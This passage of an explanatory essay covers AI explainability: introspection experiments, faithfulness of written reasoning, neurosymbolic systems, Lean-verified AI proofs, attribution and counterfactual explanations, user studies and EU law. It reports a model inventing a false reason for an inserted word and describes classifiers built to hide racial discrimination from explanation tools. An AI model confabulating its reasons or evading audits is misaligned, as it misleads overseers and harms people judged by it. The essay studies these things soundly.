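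Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Sometimes it reported one and named the concept correctly. In the successful trials, the model reported that something was unusual before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

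The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable injection strength and layer.

In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply to a sentence about a painting, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its judgement therefore drew on its earlier internal state, as a real report would, but the reason it gave was false.

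Both experiments concern the presence of a single concept. To explain an answer, the model would have to report the way in which many such states combined to produce it, which is much harder.

### Why written reasoning is not a proof

In a proof, every line has to follow from earlier lines or from the axioms by a stated rule. A language model's text does not have to meet this requirement. The model picks a likely next token, and a sentence that begins with "therefore" is often likely whether or not it follows. A model can make a false step and still reach the right answer, or write true statements that do not support its conclusion.

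Whether a model's written steps are valid is a separate question from whether they produced its answer. Suppose a model writes a loan's successive balances as 900, 800 and 700, but took the 700 from a hint. Every line is correct, so a borrower who only wants to know the balance can check the arithmetic and ignore the hint. Mathematicians likewise judge a proof by its steps, however its author first thought of the theorem. But someone who wants to know whether the model will follow a wrong hint next time needs to know that it used this one, and the correct arithmetic gives no sign of that.

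Most decisions that people want explained cannot be checked this way. "The applicant missed a payment, so the bank should refuse" may be a reasonable judgement, but the conclusion does not follow from the premise the way 800 follows from 900 + 9 − 109. Other facts could outweigh the missed payment, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether they did. For these decisions, the reader has to rely on the reasoning being faithful.

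## Can learning be combined with explicit, checkable steps?

Developers can build systems in which some steps are explicit by design, instead of asking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They can train a model that is simple enough to read, or have a network recognize things and leave the reasoning to a symbolic program. They can also let a network search for an answer by any method and accept the answer only if a proof checker verifies it.

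### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) against using opaque models for decisions with serious consequences. She objects in particular to keeping such a model and adding a separate explanation, which she says is likely to perpetuate bad practice. She recommends models that are interpretable in themselves, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

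A separate explanation of a network's decisions will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans and a simple points score to explain the decisions. The score must sometimes disagree with the network, because if they always agreed, the bank could use the score alone. If they agree on 95% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 5%. It may also be wrong for some of the 95%, since two methods can reach the same decision for different reasons.

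*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts a model as a black box if its calculations are too complicated for a person to understand or if its owner keeps them secret, so even a short formula can be a black box. The paper gives the example of Google, which replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. It points out that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes uses such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where occasional errors matter little. For high-stakes decisions, it advises always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and it doubts that a black box is ever necessary.

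That advice is easy to follow only if such a model exists. On the pneumonia records, learned rules nearly matched the best network, but logistic regression did much worse. A team that tried only logistic regression would have concluded that a readable model had to be much less accurate. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people who use machine learning do not try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know whether it would have been less accurate.

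Loan forms and medical records suit readable models because people have already chosen meaningful columns. An image classifier's inputs, however, are the brightness values of single pixels. A rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark, answer cat" is easy to read but useless, because moving the cat a few pixels to the left would change nearly every input. Some image models support a label by showing similar parts of known pictures, which gives the reader something to check, but a network still computes the similarity.

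Language raises the same difficulty. A readable model can sort film reviews by counting words, but it handles phrases like "not as good as everyone told me" poorly. Nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation, and by Søgaard's argument about size, a model large enough to do so would no longer be readable. For images and text, a more promising approach is to use a network for perception and keep the later steps readable.

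### Adding handwritten digits

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a well-known example based on a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The programmer writes the rules, and the network supplies the probabilities of some of the facts.

Its standard test is to add two handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of small images. The program needs only one rule, which in English reads:

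> The sum of image X and image Y is Z if X shows some digit, Y shows some digit, and those two digits add up to Z.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and gives the second image 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 3. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination:

| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
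| 3 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 6 |

Two combinations give 8, so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

The training examples are labeled only with their sums, so nobody has to label the individual digits. If the correct sum is 8, the combination 3 + 5 accounts for 0.72 of the 0.74 probability. Given the sum, the probability that the first image is a 3 is 0.72 / 0.74, or 97%, up from 80%. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network gives 3 a higher probability for that image, and over many examples the network learns to read digits.

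*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compared DeepProbLog with a network that had to learn the sums directly. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate, though the difference was not very large with 30,000 training examples. Its network only had to tell ten digits apart because the rule already contained the addition, while the ordinary network had to handle 100 combinations of digits.

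The benefit of explicit rules is clearer with longer numbers. Two 15-digit numbers consist of 30 images, which could show 10³⁰ combinations of digits. *DeepProofLog* (2025) avoids listing them by adding one column at a time and passing on the probability of a carry. Each column then has only 200 cases, because each of its two digits has ten possible values and there may or may not be a carry. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, this system does carry the 1 when it adds, because a programmer wrote that step.

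Like MYCIN, the system can therefore give a faithful derivation: the sum is 8 because the first image shows a 3 and the second shows a 5. The addition is exact and anyone can check it. The network's classification of the first image as a 3, however, is as hard to explain as any other network's output.

### Right sums, wrong digits

Suppose 2 and 4 appear only with each other in the training data, so the label, their sum, is always 6. A network that reads every 2 as a 1 and every 4 as a 5 also gets 6 every time, as does one that reads both as a 3. The first network's derivation, "6 because the images show a 1 and a 5", accurately describes what the program did but is wrong about which digits the images show.

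This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines as a situation in which a system predicts labels accurately and obeys its rules while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols. It can happen even with plentiful, error-free data and correct rules. Because the labels are right either way, accuracy cannot distinguish a correct system from a faulty one, and training does not favour the correct one.

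The error appears when the situation changes. Given two 2s, the network that reads them as 1s will answer 2 instead of 4. A driving system whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light can confuse the two without ever making a wrong decision. But if somebody later adds a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights, an ambulance with this system might not stop for a pedestrian.

Shortcuts arise from symmetries in the rules and examples, according to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026). A small case shows how. Suppose a network has to learn the digits 1 to 4 from sums alone, and must give each digit a different reading. If the training pairs are only 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, every sum is 5, and the network can swap digits in several ways without making an error:

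| Training pairs | Readings that get every sum right |
|---|---|
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 8 |
| The same, plus 1 with 3 | 2 |
| The same, plus 1 with 3 and 1 with 2 | 1 |

After the first addition, the only shortcut left to the network is to swap 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The pair 1 and 2 rules this out, because the swapped reading would give 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 3.

Anyone can list the possibilities when there are only four digits, but the paper proves that, in general, deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. A developer may therefore be unable to establish that a large system is free of shortcuts, even though every rule in it is readable. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often trained systems go wrong.

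The network's design matters too. In the digit examples above, the network reads each image separately, so it must read a 4 the same way wherever it appears. A network that receives both images together doesn't have this constraint. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that such a network could label every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, satisfying the rule without learning to read digits. Standard gradient training can't then correct the network, because the error is already as low as it can be.

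More varied training pairs help, as the table shows, and so does labelling some of the digits directly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which are typical examples of each symbol. It then matters whether an image resembles known 4s, as well as whether the sum is right. This requires some labels, which the original method did not need.

A system could also indicate that it is unsure which digits it has seen, but *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) explains that most such systems treat the readings of different images as independent, which can make them overconfident. Suppose the network cannot tell whether the earlier pair is 2 and 4 or 1 and 5. If it gives each possible digit a probability of 0.5, independence means that 1 + 4 and 2 + 5 are also possible, so the correct sum, 6, gets a probability of only 0.5. Complete confidence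 in either pair raises that to 1, so training rewards the network for being certain, even about the wrong pair.

### A network that searches and a program that checks

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions on a set of on–off switches. Each condition involves three switches, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Checking one setting is quick, but 30 switches have about a billion settings, and each extra switch doubles that number.

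Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can escape this kind of growth. In their hypothesis, some constant c above zero exists such that every algorithm for n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving aside constants and a smaller factor, it is

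2^(rn), where r = log log n / √(log n)

With logarithms to base 2, r is 1 for 2¹⁶ switches, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.19 for 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. It falls very slowly but eventually drops below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false.

Both companies' models also wrote proofs in Lean, a language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. Because a wrong step fails the check, it doesn't matter whether the model guessed, made thousands of mistakes along the way or found a step in a way nobody could explain. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

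This guarantee covers only the theorem as written in the Lean file. If somebody defined running time so that every algorithm took zero steps, the checker would accept a proof that 3-SAT is easy. A person therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. This weakness resembles a reasoning shortcut, since a program checks the rules but not what the symbols stand for, but it is much easier to fix because the statement is short enough for a person to read.

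People found differences between the Lean proofs and the papers. The theorem that OpenAI's model proved in Lean gives a slightly slower running time than the one in its paper, though it still refutes the hypothesis. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for this weaker bound. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) notes that both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers refer to a model of an ordinary computer. In early November, an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks that connect the two machine models for both proofs. For Anthropic's result, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one.

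A checker can help only if the answer can be stated exactly in formal terms. Nobody can write a theorem whose proof would show that a particular applicant will repay a loan or that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. A proof about a system that makes such judgements could at most establish something about its calculations, for example that raising an applicant's income never lowers their score.

### Correct proofs that few people understand

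The checker doesn't show how a model found its idea. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input. A person would need hundreds of hours to read that output, roughly ten million words, and it might not faithfully record what produced the idea. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The page that hosts the paper lists how well people understand it as "some parts".

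OpenAI's proof was also hard to follow. According to Novaknown, *Science* reported that the first version was completely unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

The algorithm's correctness alone removes an assumption that more than 800 papers rely on, since by Anthropic's count that many assume this hypothesis or a stronger one. But researchers need to know why the algorithm works to determine what else follows. For example, Fortnow explains in his post that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical use that would make up for a lack of understanding. Szeider calculated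 that it tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

People can also check that each line of a proof follows from the ones before it without understanding why the argument succeeds. Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten manuscript until every step seemed right. When Fortnow began to present the details, the supervisor asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none to give. The intuition came only years later, when Fortnow and a colleague wrote a different proof of the same result. This resembles the difference between a derivation and a justification in MYCIN.

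Experts can come to understand a proof after it is announced. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month after the announcements. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, including the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas studied that proof with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. By the time she lectured on it a few weeks later, Aaronson thought she probably understood it as well as anyone. But there may not be enough experts to study every manuscript this way.

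*Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, observes that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Until recently, an author with a correct proof of a hard theorem almost certainly understood it, but STOC's organizers no longer assume this. The committee worries about talks in which authors cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

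For its 2027 meeting, the conference therefore tests understanding separately. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires human authors, limits each to five submissions and asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes. An author must appear in the video and explain the main ideas, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* prohibit AI-generated presentations. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Both authors and reviewers may use language models, including to check proofs.

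The rules are partly a response to volume. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665. The increase could also come from researchers who understand their work well and now write it up faster, and the committee gives no count of authors who could not explain theirs. But a limit on submissions would have dealt with volume, and the video makes sense only if a correct paper is no longer good evidence that its author understands it.

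Universities face the same problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement from a group of theory faculty asking departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to examine more thoroughly than before how well the candidate understands them, for example through a blackboard talk. Fortnow adds that an AI interviewer could also test this understanding, but expects departments to feel queasy about using one.

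## What explanation can the user of an opaque system get?

A bank that refuses a loan because of a network's output cannot print a trace of the reasoning the way MYCIN could. But it can run the network as often as it likes on altered versions of the application. The two most common kinds of explanation, feature attribution and counterfactuals, both come from such runs.

Suppose Nina earns 27,000 a year and missed a payment last year. The bank's network gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to those who score at least 60. Nina scores 50. The bank changes her income and payment record, leaves the rest of her application alone, and gets these scores:

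| Income | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58 | 40 |
| 27,000 | 66 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 68 | 60 |
| 40,000 | 70 | 62 |

### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution assigns each fact a share of the responsibility for an output. A widely used version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

The method needs somebody to compare Nina with, for example an applicant with an income of 40,000 and no missed payment, who scores 70. The bank replaces this applicant's facts with Nina's one at a time and records how far the score moves. The order matters:

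- If income changes first, the score falls by 4 (from 70 to 66), and the missed payment then takes off another 16.
- If the missed payment comes first, the score falls by 8 (from 70 to 62), and the lower income then takes off another 12.

A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

income: (−4 − 12) / 2 = −8

missed payment: (−16 − 8) / 2 = −12

The two values add up to −20, the whole difference between Nina's score and the other applicant's. The bank could therefore tell Nina that her income lowered her score by 8 points and the missed payment lowered it by 12.

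Nina might conclude that she would have scored 62 without the missed payment, but the table gives 66. Compared with the better-off applicant, the lower income alone lowers the score by 4 points and the missed payment alone lowers it by 8, yet together they lower it by 20. The other 8 points come from the combination, and the Shapley value divides them equally between the two facts. In the points clerk's score, a missed payment lowers the total by three points whatever else is true, so its Shapley value is −3. The method works best for models that are already easy to understand, and it hides the interactions that make networks hard to read.

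The result also depends on whom the bank compares Nina with. Compared with an applicant who has an income of 20,000, no missed payment and a score of 58, Nina gains 9 points for her income and loses 17 for her missed payment. The bank could now tell her that her income counted in her favour. Both statements are accurate, but Nina can't interpret either one unless she knows which comparison the bank used. Programs often average over many comparison applicants, which makes the choice of comparison less arbitrary but harder for Nina to notice.

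With many facts there are too many combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Many of the combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real people's records but not on the artificial records that attribution programs create. The resulting explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

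For images, attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have influenced the output most. Søgaard describes these maps as very small linear models, with one number for each input, used in place of the whole network. They are much easier to understand than the network, but he cites research suggesting that existing methods approximate it unreliably.

### What would have changed the decision

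A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. The bank could tell Nina, "With 3,000 more in income, you would have got the loan." In the table, an income of 30,000 brings her score to exactly 60, which is enough for approval. Nina learns from this explanation how far she was from approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing the model's inner workings.

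Nina doesn't learn that the missed payment mattered too, and that she would have scored 66 without it. Both counterfactuals are true, and the bank chooses which one to give her. Suppose the network also marks down applicants from her postcode, and would have given her 61 if she lived across the river. The bank could still answer with the sentence about income. That explanation would be true, but Nina wouldn't know from it that she had grounds for a complaint.

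The sentence also doesn't guarantee the result of a new application. The bank changed one entry on a form and held the others fixed, but people can rarely change only one thing about their lives. If Nina moves to a better-paid job, she will have spent less time with her employer, which may bring her score back down. The bank may also have retrained the network by the time she reapplies. As in the asthma case, a change that improves her score may not make her more likely to repay.

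A bank could explain a network's output to a customer by pointing to past customers whose records shaped the network's response to people like her. Some methods estimate which training examples influenced an output, but Søgaard considers them generally unreliable and hard to evaluate. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data in the same order will be influenced by different examples. The customers the bank cites might therefore depend on the random weights its network started with.

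### Short or faithful

All these methods leave things out, as any summary of a large network must, and Søgaard describes the choice as a trade-off between brevity and faithfulness. In his formulation, a good explanation keeps this sum as small as possible:

disagreement with the network + λ × size of the explanation

λ sets how much accuracy the reader will give up for brevity. With a high λ, the bank might tell Nina only that a low income and a missed payment count against her. With a lower λ, it could add that a missed payment takes off 8 points at an income of 40,000 but 16 at 27,000. Even the longer explanation would leave out much of what the network does with her application.

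Søgaard hopes this formulation will let researchers measure what an explanation gains and loses, and perhaps prove guarantees about it. But a guarantee about average disagreement would be of limited use to Nina, since the explanation could still be wrong about her.

More than 15,000 papers have mentioned "Explainable AI" since 2016, but no method of explaining AI systems has scientific consensus, according to *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab.

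They also describe French public bodies that calculate benefits with plain systems of rules. A 2023 report found that these bodies could not explain the results, because the code was several decades old and programmers had added each change in the law as another layer. So an applicant may be unable to get an explanation even from a symbolic program if the organization that runs it no longer understands it.

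### Do explanations help people judge a model's advice?

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. That trust is useful only if it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explaining an AI's advice helps people make better decisions. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some also received explanations of the advice. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not increase this improvement. They made participants more likely to accept the advice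 whether it was right or wrong.

In the randomized study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The AI's explanations were maps of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

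| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The maps for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. But clinicians who received them did only about two points better than those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

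People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see exactly how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who could see the calculation were better at predicting what a simple model would do, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, for example about an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

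Explanations help more when they make the answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports experiments in which people used an AI's advice to find the exit of a maze. In hard mazes, participants followed wrong advice less often when they also received an explanation, because checking the advice then took less work than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference. A reader can see whether a route through a maze works, as with a line of a proof, but neither Nina nor a loan officer can check a list of point values this way.

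In a wider review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that adding explanations made no significant difference. Most of this research concerns people who use a model's advice to make decisions, whereas Nina is the person the decision is about. She already has reason to distrust the refusal, and she needs an explanation that gives her something to dispute.

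### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case like Nina's in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

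An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, and another court had to decide what the agency must tell CK. The second court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the information.

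The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so even a complete derivation from a symbolic program would fail if it were too long to follow. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its calculations are complicated.

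The judgment suggests that one way to comply is to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which a national court could find sufficiently transparent. This is a counterfactual, and several rows of Nina's table would probably be enough. The single sentence about income probably would not, because she could not learn from it that her payment record and postcode had also counted.

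The Court therefore requires an explanation to be both short and faithful. Søgaard treats these two qualities as a trade-off. A bank that uses a points score can easily provide both, but the judgment does not settle how much detail a bank may leave out when no short account of its network is fully accurate.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that claims this must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. A country may not simply exempt trade secrets from disclosure, as Austrian law generally did. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, notes that the Court only interprets EU law in such cases, so the Austrian court had to decide what information CK would get.

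### Article 86 and its date

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Nina may fall outside it if a loan officer seriously considers the network's score and then refuses her. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organization makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

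The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR. That seems correct for fully automated refusals like CK's. The right is likely to be most useful for decisions that involve both a person and a model.

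It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate start date. But the EU amended the Act in July, and the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the authorities responsible.

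Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the postponed provisions. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment did not postpone it directly, but the article depends on that classification. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Nina therefore has no claim under Article 86. She could reply that legislators would have listed the right if they had wanted to postpone it. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

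### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that demands for explanation can be misplaced, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they could observe the results. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and verify its accuracy.

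The study of clinicians supports his view. The X-ray maps did little to protect them from the biased models, but a test on patients over 80 would have exposed the pneumonia model's bias. A persuasive explanation could do harm if a hospital accepted it instead of running such a test.

London's argument depends on testing a system in the way people will use it. Researchers could not do this with the pneumonia network of the 1990s, because they had records only of hospital patients. Lenders have a similar problem, because a bank can see repayment records only for the applicants it accepts. To measure its network's mistakes properly, the bank would have to lend to some of the applicants the network rejects, as a kind of clinical trial.

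Suppose the bank found that 900 of every 1,000 people it refuses would have defaulted. That might justify using the network, but it would not help the 100 who would have repaid, because the figure does not identify them. A patient who takes lithium can find out whether it works for her and stop if it does not, but a refused applicant cannot show that the network was wrong about her, because she has no loan to repay.

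This is why the Court of Justice links explanation to the right to contest a decision. People who do not understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot fully use their right to express their views on it or challenge it. If Nina learns that the missed payment counted against her, she may be able to show that the bank's own error delayed it. If she learns that her postcode counted against her, she can object that it should not count at all. Both objections concern a single decision, so she could be right about either even if the network is more accurate than any loan officer.

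The reply also raises the standard for the explanation. Nina can make some challenges without one, since she has a separate right to see her data and correct any mistakes. But if the postcode made the difference and the bank tells her only about her income, she will collect payslips for her appeal and leave the postcode unchallenged.
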